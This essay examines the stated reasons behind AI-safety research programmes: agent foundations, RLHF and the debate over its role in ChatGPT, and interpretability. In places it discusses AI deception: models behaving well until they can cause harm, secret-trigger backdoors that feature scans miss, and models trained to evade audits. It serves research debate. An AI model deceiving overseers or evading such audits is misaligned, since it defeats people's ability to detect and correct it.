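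Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude that every measure must fail in this way. He thinks some concepts have a "True Name", a mathematical formulation that holds up however hard anyone optimises against it. For example, suppose engineers worry that a secure device leaks its internal signals by radio. If they design it so that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal one, an adversary can still recover information using more complicated statistics. Making the mutual information between the two signals zero would prevent the adversary from learning anything about the internal signal from the radio signal, whatever statistics they used.

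A leaked signal can be uncorrelated with an internal signal and still reveal information about it. Let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal be Y = X². The average of X is 0, and so is the average of XY, because XY = X³. The covariance is therefore 0 − 0 × 2/3 = 0, and so is the correlation. Yet an eavesdropper who sees Y = 0 knows that X = 0, and one who sees Y = 1 knows that X is either −1 or 1.

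Mutual information measures how much uncertainty the eavesdropper loses. Before listening, she is missing log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Afterwards, she is missing nothing a third of the time and one bit two thirds of the time, or about 0.667 bits on average. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.918 bits, so the device reveals more than half of the secret even though the correlation is zero.

The guarantee covers only the radio signal, and an adversary could still measure the device's power consumption. A True Name for "goal" would likewise protect people only in situations that fit its assumptions.

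Researchers would need such formulations for human values, or for a possible substitute such as doing what a person means. With True Names for "optimiser" and "goal", they could also inspect a trained system for goals that nobody intended. Researchers looking for these True Names soon find that they also need definitions of world models, abstraction and counterfactuals, which are also on MIRI's list.

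Wentworth concedes that people sometimes succeed without a True Name. Markets produced decent nails long before economists had a robust theory of markets, and one-time pads, which encrypt each message with a random key used only once, were intuitively secure before anyone could prove it. He replies that people also got markets and encryption wrong by accident, often disastrously, and that a misaligned AI may look fine until it is too late. The argument would fail if the concepts alignment needs have no robust formulation, or if a safe system never has to put much optimization pressure on its proxies.

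Wentworth himself judged that the post "mostly fails". It explains the abstract reasons, but he thought conveying the intuitions would require following the many paths by which researchers actually arrive at these questions. He therefore openly offered the post as a simplification, and warned that a better one would not be ready for a while. Still, one reader reported that the existing post had motivated them to work on agent foundations.

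### The dispute over experiments

If the operative reason for agent foundations is to produce a mathematical theory of real agents, someone has to check that the mathematics describes them. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025), who does mathematical research on the nature of agents, tried to explain why he planned no experiments. He found it hard even to think how experiments would be relevant to his work. Powerful agents do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for a test, and he thought existing AI models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. He believed researchers already have enough information about agents but have not understood it.

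His model was computability theory, the mathematics of what computers can and cannot do. Alan Turing worked out much of it in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Altair suggested that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Commenters replied that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, and that the practical use came later.

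A commenter who does not work on AI safety argued that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that people overlook this because they hear only about the successes. He suggested that computation may be unusually easy to formalise, so a theory of agents need not turn out as well as the theory of computation did. He also pointed out that humans and current AI models are both somewhat agent-like and easy to study. If a theory explains nothing about either, he saw no reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI.

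Altair's replies were more moderate than his post. He said he had not used "experiments" to mean all contact with reality, and that he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched reality. After more than three years he had no theory ready to check, and he would not be surprised if getting one took a few more years. When someone compared the field to string theory, he said he wanted a theory that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that current models don't display the phenomenon, unless he expects the finished theory to cover a wider range of systems than the ones that prompted it.

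Another commenter offered an example of such a prediction. He had expected language models to be reasonably good, without further training, at approximating Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours simple hypotheses. He reported that a study had found this. He described the link to the theory as very loose, but the example shows that ideas from this tradition can yield testable claims about existing models.

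Another answer to the demand for experiments is that alignment is the field's motivation but not its technical subject. One writer on the forum compared agent foundations to climate science. A climate scientist may choose a problem because solving it could help limit climate change, and she should keep checking that belief, but her daily work is to understand the climate. Similarly, a theorist can study how stable an agent's goals are without asking how to make them match ours. On this view, a mathematical result needs no immediate safety application. But the belief that the work will eventually help still has to pass the refutation test, which someone must remember to apply.

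The argument resumed in 2026. *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* compares parts of the field to the work of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who wrote formulas for concepts he had never made precise. It argues that researchers should state their assumptions, ideally as axioms. One reader replied that nobody can do empirical work on a superintelligence that does not exist. Another thought researchers can still learn something from current systems about which kinds of superintelligence people are likely to build.

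A third, who had given a talk on the field in Tokyo, complained that most of its research programmes still dealt with the idealised agents of 2014. He wanted to know whether ChatGPT uses logical induction, MIRI's proposed method for handling logical uncertainty, and whether Claude finds the abstractions that Wentworth's theory describes. He would have welcomed either a successful application or an explanation of why the mathematics did not apply.

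In June another forum writer rejected the idea that agent foundations "needs empirical grounding". The writer argued that if the subject is well defined, like computability, it will end as a self-contained body of proofs, and if it is not, researchers should clear up the confusion and study whatever remains. Experiments would fall outside the field either way. That may be right about a finished theory, but researchers are still choosing their definitions, and evidence about real agents could help them choose. The writer conceded that empirical work might show which parts were worth pursuing, which is most of what the critics wanted.

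Also in June, *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* complained that the field's progress never makes its goal feel closer, and that nobody has a principled argument that the goal is impossible. It said that people instead fail and give up, and that nobody seems to know exactly what agent foundations should be doing.

### MIRI's departure

MIRI gave up on the work in 2024. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, MIRI had grown more pessimistic that such research would produce significant results in time. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that senior leaders had considered sponsoring the team as an independent group but decided to part ways with it. By then MIRI was putting most of its effort into policy and communications, in the hope of an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI.

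A newsletter reader found this puzzling, since a halt would be valuable partly because it would give alignment researchers more time. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf explained that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though the respondent thought it was good that the research existed. Another reader wanted the research to continue for a different reason, so that it would be ready if AI systems became able to help with it.

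Demski lost his job when MIRI closed the team. About a month later, he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had no funding yet and was going back to his research anyway. He and MIRI's leaders had supported the same programme for years, but he continued after they lost hope of results in time and stopped. He may have been more optimistic about the timing, or may have thought the work worth doing even at poor odds.

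### Which form of gap fits

Plurality fits this history best. Rice and Manheim found several arguments behind one programme, and a commenter on Rice's post noted that MIRI's researchers had different ideas about how the world was most likely to get an aligned AI. Simplification also appears in the rocket dialogue, True Names and Altair's post, though Altair defended a milder position when questioned. There is little evidence for substitution, because the people who taught these arguments mostly seem to have believed them.

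Rationalisation is harder to rule out. Taylor admitted that intuition had guided the choice of topics, which one would expect from researchers who simply liked decision theory, but also from researchers with good judgement they could not articulate. MIRI's leaders ended a programme they had championed for a decade when they lost hope in it, which counts against rationalisation, at least for them. Their decision would be stronger evidence if they had said beforehand what would make them stop.

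Their decision also depended on the premise, implicit in the four arguments, that the results would arrive before dangerous AI did. A critic who spent the 2010s attacking the idea of an exact theory of rationality would not have addressed this premise.

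## The reasons given for training models on human feedback

Researchers who wanted to make AI safe did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI later used the method in ChatGPT, which UBS estimated had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. More people therefore had a financial reason to accept a weak argument for RLHF than for agent foundations, which never made anyone much money.

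### How the training works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explained how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They started from GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next piece of text on a web page. The training then had three stages:

1. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
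2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to predict which answer people would prefer.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to get higher scores. Nobody rated these answers by hand.

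The reward model gives each answer A a score, r(A). In the standard formula, the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's score is 1 higher, it is about 73%, and if A's score is 2 higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

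In the third stage, the language model also loses points for answers that the first-stage model would have been very unlikely to give. This penalty is meant to stop the language model from optimising too hard for the reward model's score, which is only a proxy.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their RLHF procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in any broader sense. This is more careful than the usual short explanation that RLHF teaches a model what people want.

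### Christiano's reasons

Paul Christiano helped invent the method but never expected the simple version to be enough. In his January 2023 retrospective, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he explained that people would find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an AI's actions, and that an AI might behave well until it could cause serious harm, then cause it too quickly for anyone to stop it.

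Christiano hoped to deal with these problems through scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One proposal was debate between AI systems. In his own proposal, iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts, AI assistants answer the parts, and a new model learns to produce the combined answer directly. Jan Leike proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate the work of other AI systems.

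All of these need a model that can learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought this was impractical, so they took no interest in what might go wrong with it later. He worked on RLHF partly to show it could be done and partly to get people working on its flaws.

Paul Christiano first wrote about training models on human feedback in 2015. When he joined OpenAI full time in 2017, he considered using an algorithm in place of human raters, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing. The first experiments trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. A prototype with language models that year did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined in mid-2017 and wanted to move on from RLHF to debate, then started a larger team, which finished its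 first language model project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some of the team went on to make InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

Christiano also says in the retrospective that it was hard to interest people in a speculative flaw in RLHF when nobody had built RLHF or seen the flaw. He thought that much of the earlier alignment research would be necessary only if RLHF needed an impossible amount of human feedback, so it was worth finding out whether it did. He also wanted alignment researchers to get experience making complicated ideas work. Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated, and Christiano thought this judgement had little to do with experience of building things.

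Christiano's short explanation, then, is a case of substitution. Showing him that raters' approval is a poor guide to what people want would have told him something he already half believed. But he writes that if the whole approach of training AI on human evaluations could not work, that would be a "pretty powerful argument against RLHF", because most of its benefits would not be real. This objection is a crux, although he published it after he had done the work.

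In the comments he also described the criticism he found most compelling, which was that he could have left RLHF for others to develop and worked on something else, because most of the methods meant to follow it did not work well until there were models later than GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

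### How much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT

Many people in AI safety thought RLHF had done harm by making AI more useful, which brought in money and sped up the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano replied that RLHF had made little difference to profits so far, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the retrospective appeared, found this baffling so soon after the launch of ChatGPT. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he said that RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. He had spent two years telling people that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI, and this had been the main point of disagreement in arguments over whether to work on RLHF. He recalled that Christiano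 had thought such a large effect unlikely, but said he might be misremembering.

Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded for other reasons. OpenAI had made it a conversational assistant that anybody could easily use, and the public had not yet noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

In the best-known measurement, Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. For the kind of request that OpenAI's customers made, human feedback made a small model more useful than one over 100 times its size. It did not make the small model more capable in general, and RLHF lowered scores on some standard language tests until the team adjusted the method.

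Ngo uses this result against Christiano in *What just happened?*, and says the larger model had already had supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on good examples. But the sentence he quotes is about plain GPT-3, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of the imitation stage before it. Other figures in the InstructGPT paper are more helpful. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few examples in its prompt, so adding examples closed some of the gap. They preferred InstructGPT to the team's own supervised baseline about 73% of the time, which is a clear advantage for RLHF, though a company that put the same effort into writing better examples might have reduced it.

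Ngo reports a different caveat from Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR. She thought the result was probably overfitted, because the model had been trained to win the labellers' approval. Ouyang and colleagues had partly checked for this in a preliminary experiment, in which contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. InstructGPT had therefore probably not just learned the tastes of particular individuals, but it could still have learned what contractors in general reward, such as answers that look thorough at a glance. Ngo first wrote that the caveat did not change his point much, but when a reader asked why, he conceded that overfitting could plausibly make the factor of 100 much smaller.

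Commenters also compared two models that OpenAI sold before ChatGPT. The earlier one, text-davinci-002, was trained to imitate answers that people rated highly, while text-davinci-003 was trained with full RLHF. Christiano thought the difference was real but modest. Someone who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year said the big improvement came earlier, between the original model and 002. Another user had run small Turing tests on 002, found them unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was far better at dialogue. The comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have changed the training data, and some people count 002's training as a kind of reinforcement learning.

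Habryka later took Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users, as a sign of what a company gets without RLHF. He called it "economically unviable". But outsiders had only guessed that Microsoft left RLHF out, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they had seemed to once they compared numbers. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion would add 2–5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated closer to 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano also guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Nobody can check these numbers, and they don't account for the race Habryka feared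 between Google and Microsoft, which would make AI harder to regulate.

### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that people would have gained little by avoiding RLHF, even if it did speed up AI, because avoiding it would have created an overhang, a store of possible progress that nobody has used yet. If developers avoided RLHF for three years, chips would get cheaper and models would get bigger, but the models would stay awkward to use, so most people would underestimate them. When somebody then added RLHF, improvements that would have been spread over three years would arrive within months.

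Christiano thought this effect would cancel most of the benefit of the delay. He expected the great majority of useful safety research to happen once AI systems were close to being dangerous, because researchers could then study the failures they feared. He therefore cared about how long that last period would be. For the same reason, he preferred that training the first transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, since developers who start from low spending can increase it very quickly.

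This argument answers an objection, and Christiano does not list it among his reasons for working on RLHF. If he decided the argument was wrong, he would probably still defend the work, as long as he believed it had brought powerful AI only a few days closer. Someone who accepted Habryka's estimates would need the argument much more to defend the work.

Ngo thinks the argument is bad because, on the simplest model of progress, people who do things earlier can do more later. Christiano himself had argued that AI would speed up AI research gradually, which implies that early progress compounds. Ngo also complains that people pick whichever input to AI they want to speed up and assume that some other input will hold progress back. One person defends faster algorithms and another defends more investment, until no input is left to hold progress back. People usually named the supply of computer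 chips as the limit, but Ngo finds that unconvincing given that AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

A commenter replied that Ngo was attacking a different argument. Everyone agreed that early work on AI brings the dangerous period closer. The claim was that progress during that period would be slower, because fewer chips would exist by then. This version of the argument is coherent, but it fails if early successes persuade companies to build chips sooner, and the commenter admitted this might happen. Another commenter, who used to find the overhang argument extremely convincing, said recent events were reasonable evidence against it.

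### What the companies' papers said

Christiano co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, but its introduction gives a more immediate reason for the work. Language models made up facts, produced toxic text and failed to follow instructions, and hundreds of applications were already using them.

DeepMind's equivalent was Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF in a project that Irving led. The Sparrow paper's title stated the aim of improving the "alignment of dialogue agents". Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later gave a commercial reason for valuing the work. He said that the raw models were not very compelling to talk to, and that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

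Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, made the fullest argument. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that researchers once had a good excuse for not working on alignment directly, because there were no highly capable, general-purpose AI systems to study. With large language models, that excuse no longer applied, so Anthropic would try to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless.

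Some of the researchers most worried about alignment expected very powerful AI to pose a different kind of problem. Askell and colleagues shared this concern but thought the best place to start was with existing models. If they succeeded in aligning these, they could study whether their methods extended to stronger ones. If they kept failing, they would learn which problems were hardest and have a persuasive argument for caution. They also pointed out that some proposals for aligning more advanced AI use models to train or evaluate each other, so those proposals may depend on how well a model can learn human preferences.

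Much of this reasoning is Christiano's, and it is publicly available. Anthropic's researchers also published their doubts. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they described their progress so far as "step one" and worried that their techniques might align models only "on the surface". A newcomer who had heard only that RLHF teaches models what people want could have corrected that impression by reading these sources in an afternoon.

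A result from Askell and colleagues also bears on the dispute about ChatGPT. They compared models that had learned to imitate good answers with models that had learned people's preferences between answers. Learning from preferences worked much better on tasks where answers can be ranked from worse to better, such as summarising, but made little difference where answers are either right or wrong. The test measured how well a model could recognise a good answer, not how well it could write one. Still, the result suggests that a well-informed person in 2021 had some reason to expect RLHF to beat imitation in a chatbot.

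### Ngo's charge of rationalisation

Ngo doubts that these arguments explain what people did, though he doesn't deny that people had them. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a piece of research, so someone who wants to do it can nearly always imagine a future in which it helps. Ngo thinks that money, prestige and the wish to have an impact led researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to favour the futures that suited them. He adds that people in the field were too polite to call this motivated reasoning at the time.

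One of Ngo's examples is the growth of OpenAI's language models. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about human values. According to Ngo, Amodei justified scaling up to GPT-2 and GPT-3 in large part by saying that it would help alignment research. Ngo believes that Irving supported this strategy and that Christiano opposed it internally.

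Another example is WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet. Ngo recalls John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, presenting it as an alignment project, arguing that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT later reused much of WebGPT's code. A commenter who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team remembers telling the people involved that this was obviously not a good theory of how to reduce risk.

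Ngo is especially scornful of Anthropic's first paper. He says Askell and colleagues built an assistant to have something to align, rather than setting out to make an existing one safer. He admits he doesn't know which of them sincerely believed they were helping alignment more than capabilities, and which were rationalising.

If RLHF was the first step towards scalable oversight, further steps should have followed. Ngo's strongest evidence is that, in his view, they mostly didn't. He knows of only two attempts at more principled work on scalable oversight at OpenAI, neither of which went very far, and he says Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI systems. He also points out that Christiano's safety argument for amplification relied heavily on imitation, whereas the language model papers added reinforcement learning to get better performance. Ngo sees little difference between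 the work in these papers and what a far-sighted person who only wanted more powerful AI would have done.

But Christiano's explanation, that the later methods needed much larger models, fits the delay equally well. And if sincere and insincere researchers would have written the same papers, readers can't tell from the papers whether the researchers were sincere.

Ngo also retracted a claim about Amodei's motives that he could not support. He had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably as they grow. One commenter replied that OpenAI had withheld the results for about six months. Another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing them. Ngo explained that he had inferred his claim from Amodei's role as team leader and senior author, and he still suspected that the source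 was being too charitable.

### Incentives and belief

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, thought that Ngo underestimated how hard it is to behave better. At a retreat in early 2023, Kulveit's group discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable. The group published none of them and went back to theory. Kulveit believes that if it had pursued these ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and more famous. Instead, it had trouble keeping staff and raising money for the next few years, and got almost no credit for not pursuing them.

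He also disagreed about how people rationalise. He thought their beliefs shift until the well-paid job seems harmless, or even helpful, and that they rarely decide to help destroy the world for a lot of money. Intelligent people, in his view, produce smarter justifications. He doubted that most people could turn down rewards for long without their beliefs shifting in this way, so he preferred changing the incentives to relying on self-sacrifice.

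One commenter objected that the choice is easy for anyone who remembers that they are likely to die if AI goes wrong, and that he would much rather live than have a few million dollars. Kulveit accepted that he and perhaps a few dozen people he knew could sensibly reason like this. Ngo answered that he was mainly writing for such people, because a few leaders who did this well would make it easier for everyone else. He also acknowledged that his money and prestige came from working at OpenAI, and that this should make readers more sceptical of his advice.

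Kulveit gave no data for these claims about human nature, but they are consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people have poor access to the causes of their own judgements. If he is right, Ngo's word "insincere" is misleading, since a researcher could sincerely believe her argument for RLHF even if her salary led her to believe it.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended the work itself. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that he ought to change his own career if those choices had made things worse, but he was not convinced that they had. He argued that researchers need to try the simple method first. If debate seemed to work but nobody had tested plain RLHF, nobody would know whether the debate had helped or only the human ratings. He also thought the situation could easily be worse, since current AI systems could do a great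 deal of damage but mostly do not. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of this to luck. Marks agreed with Ngo about overhangs, and called the arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

### Sincere and right, sincere and wrong, or rationalised

The researchers who gave safety arguments for RLHF may have been sincere and right, sincere and wrong, or rationalising. The effects of RLHF can help show whether they were right, but reveal very little about their sincerity, because both sincere and rationalised arguments can turn out right or wrong. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, a reply to earlier writing by Ngo, argues that ordinary mistakes explain most cases where activists achieve the opposite of what they wanted.

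The date a reason was first published is better evidence of whether it was sincere. Christiano published his first post on training models on human feedback in 2015, two years before he took a full-time job at OpenAI, so he can hardly have invented the idea to justify the job. By Ngo's account, the argument that browsing would make a model honest has no such history.

A commenter pointed out that Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for a small organisation that does alignment theory, which is an odd move for people seeking prestige. Ngo replied that a few years at a leading company give a person most of the prestige available, so people who leave then give up less than it seems.

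Approval from people with nothing to gain also helps justify the research. One commenter reminded Ngo that Yudkowsky had liked the RLHF paper. Another corrected this, saying that Yudkowsky had praised a later paper on summarising text because it recognised that its method would break down if pushed too hard, and measured how much. Even so, Ngo said that this moved him a bit towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

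Finally, we can look at how people respond to bad news. Ngo finds it suspicious that Christiano's retrospective, published two months after ChatGPT came out, did not originally mention it, and that Christiano did not discuss the InstructGPT results, although he co-wrote the paper. This criticism is fair, but Christiano also volunteered that he had been wrong by a factor of a hundred about when the next methods would work, which would be awkward to admit if he only wanted to defend his past.

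I think the evidence suggests that Christiano was sincere. Whether he was right depends on how much ChatGPT owed to RLHF and on whether scalable oversight ever works on systems that people cannot check. Ngo's argument is more persuasive about the companies as a whole, where many people with different reasons gained from the same decisions, but it does not show which of them were rationalising. He concedes that he cannot prove that an honest accounting would go against RLHF, because the counterfactuals are too hard to evaluate. That is partly why he wants researchers to state their cruxes publicly in future. The most useful evidence about the past would be OpenAI's internal documents from 2017 to 2020, especially any that show whether people were already saying, before the company decided to build bigger models, that alignment research needed them.

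## The reasons given for interpretability research

A model that has learned to win people's approval may give the answers they want to hear. Interpretability researchers hope to work around this problem by examining what the model computes, so they don't have to rely only on what it writes.

### The public argument

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made this case to a general audience in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared looking for a deceptive AI by talking to it with looking for a terrorist by asking people whether they are terrorists. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI, with a high chance of revealing a tendency to lie or seek power, along with many other faults. Developers could scan a model, retrain it to fix what they found, and scan it again. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

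He also gave legal and commercial reasons. Lenders cannot use a model to assess mortgages where the law requires them to explain their decisions, and he wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage by offering explanations.

The scan would make people safer only if researchers found the relevant features, covered enough of the model, interpreted those features correctly and acted on the result.

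A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that corresponds to a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Most single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each one across many of them. Researchers call this superposition and have mainly used sparse autoencoders to undo it. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of numbers that describes a layer's activity at some moment, turns it into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and then uses the longer list to approximate the original. Training penalises it both for errors in the approximation and for using many entries of the longer list, so it learns to describe the activity at each moment with only a few entries. Researchers hope that each entry will match a concept people recognise, but a model may also use concepts that people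 don't have.

Coverage is a bigger problem. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, perhaps 3% of the total, since Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. A long list of harmless features also doesn't show that a model has no harmful ones. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) attacked most of the arguments for this kind of work, and he later added the example of a model that behaves badly only when it sees a secret trigger. He expected that an autoencoder trained on text without the trigger would reveal no feature for deception.

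Researchers can also misread a feature. A model may have a feature for lying because it needs to recognise lies in novels, and Segerie distinguished knowing about lies from being able to lie and from actually lying. He also quoted an argument by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, that a model might seize power if it got the chance without ever having planned to. Scanning the model beforehand would then reveal no such plan, just as scanning a robot that cleans a factory would reveal no plan for what to do in a jungle.

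Finally, an interpretability audit is useful only if someone acts on the results. Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, argued in 2022 that if an audit finds a model safe, the company would have released it safely without the audit. If the audit finds it dangerous, the company will hold it back, but a less careful company may then release something similar. On this view, the audit helps only if it convinces other people. A year later, Shah thought he had undersold audits, because companies may race less against a rival they know checks its models thoroughly. Instead of holding a dangerous model back, developers could train it until the audit stops finding faults, but this might only teach the model to evade detection.

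Amodei acknowledged that there was still a gap between theory and practical value. In one Anthropic experiment, a team planted a fault in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was a fault to find, and an auditor of a new model would not know whether there was one.

### Nineteen reasons

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) lists 19 arguments for interpretability research that Neel Nanda had heard. Nanda, who was then at Anthropic and now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, warned that some of them overlapped. They fall into roughly five groups.

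| What interpretability would do | Number of arguments | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find faults in a model | 4 | Check a finished model for deception before release |
| Improve training | 4 | Reward a model for doing the right thing for the right reasons |
| Increase understanding | 5 | Predict how future systems will behave |
| Change what people do | 5 | Give regulators a way to audit models |
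| Help in some unspecified way | 1 | Understanding a black box can hardly be useless |

Nanda ran a small discussion group in which people scored each argument for interpretability research out of ten. Speeding up other alignment research scored highest, followed by checking a model for deception and auditing a finished model more generally. Helping rival developers trust each other scored lowest. Nanda described the scores as off-the-cuff and told readers not to take them seriously. He was keener than the others on auditing finished models, while they preferred to use interpretability during training.

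He later wrote that the list had taken him one to three hours. He was unsure how much researchers should think about such arguments from day to day, rather than just trying to do good science, but he thought it was better to have many of them in mind than to reason backwards from a single fragile one.

The refutation test is hard to apply here, because a researcher who accepts several of the arguments can carry on after one is refuted. Nanda collected other people's arguments as well as his own, so his long list is better evidence of varied reasons within the field than of rationalisation by him, although someone who already enjoyed the work and went looking for reasons would also end up with a long list.

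Nanda gave his own reasons more clearly in a February 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked why he did this research, he first said that it was "just really fun", which mattered quite a lot to him, and then that it was also very important. Filan asked him to compare two stories. In one, researchers use interpretability to check whether a particular model is safe. In the other, they build a general science of neural networks, which helps with problems that nobody can name yet.

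Nanda found the auditing story "somewhat more compelling" than the science story. He wasn't sure that a better science of neural networks would reduce the risk from AI, and it might increase the risk by helping people build more powerful systems. Yet he described much of the field's current work as figuring out the basic rules of networks, and thought it could be a mistake to be too goal-directed about basic science. The work he described looked more like the science story, but this is compatible with his preference for the auditing story if auditors need the science first.

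Other researchers were divided as well. The organiser of a workshop in summer 2023 asked people which uses of a model's internals excited them most, and reported the answers in *Impact stories for model internals*. The three people who answered before the workshop each had a different favourite: scientific understanding, editing models and auditing. The organiser was surprised by how much people's motives differed, though the sample was tiny and self-selected.

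### Segerie's critique

Segerie began by criticising Nanda's list and ended up answering it entry by entry. His main objection was that other methods would probably achieve each of the goals people had for interpretability better. He argued, for instance, that people who want AI companies to cooperate should work on cooperation, and that people who want to catch a deceptive model should test its behaviour. He predicted that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a model, it would probably have done so by ordinary prompting.

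The best argument he could find for interpretability was that it attracts technical people to AI safety. It had attracted him. He wanted to use his background in mathematics and machine learning, and went into interpretability "without asking too many questions". At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability. He thought too high a proportion of junior researchers worked on it.

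The replies raised many different arguments against his position. Ngo objected to judging basic science by its foreseeable uses. Shah described his team's interpretability work as mainly a bet on creating "new affordances", or new things alignment researchers could do. For example, two AI systems in a debate might be able to criticise each other's internal reasoning as well as their stated arguments. Shah did not usually choose projects by reasoning backwards from such examples, but he wanted researchers to try their tools on practical tasks, because people who have misunderstood a model will fail at those tasks.

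Abram Demski, an agent foundations researcher, was considering interpretability work and read Segerie's essay open to being dissuaded. He was mostly unconvinced, as he thought many of Segerie's points showed only that existing work was unimpressive, so the solution was to do better work.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view was closer to Segerie's. He thought mechanistic interpretability would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. By his standard, researchers should be able to explain almost any randomly chosen part of a model well enough to build a replacement as good as the original would have been after 90% of its training. He estimated that the full explanation of a trillion-parameter model would fill at least 200,000 pages, and he judged the field to be very far from meeting this standard.

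Around the start of 2025, Segerie graded his earlier claims. He decided he had been too confident that nobody could list a model's features, and sparse autoencoders had surprised him. He had also been wrong to fear that useful results would be too dangerous to publish, and he had undervalued understanding models. But he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that clearly beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model, although he mentioned one company's claim to have one. He stood by his general advice. He had by then left interpretability to co-found an organisation working on AI safety in France.

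He is therefore a fairly good example of someone who changed course after rejecting the arguments for his work, although he says those arguments were not why he started it.

### Nanda gives up on high reliability

Nanda also changed his mind. He used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one, because a sufficiently clever AI can imitate good behaviour but faking its own thoughts seems much harder. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) rejected this view because the people who argued for it held behavioural tests to a very high standard and did not apply the same standard to interpretability. Even the best interpretability tools have errors, and researchers can always miss something.

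One commenter suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid having to prove that it has no deceptive part by running only the part they understood. Someone else agreed in principle, but said that existing explanations accounted for 20–50% of the tiny parts of models that they covered.

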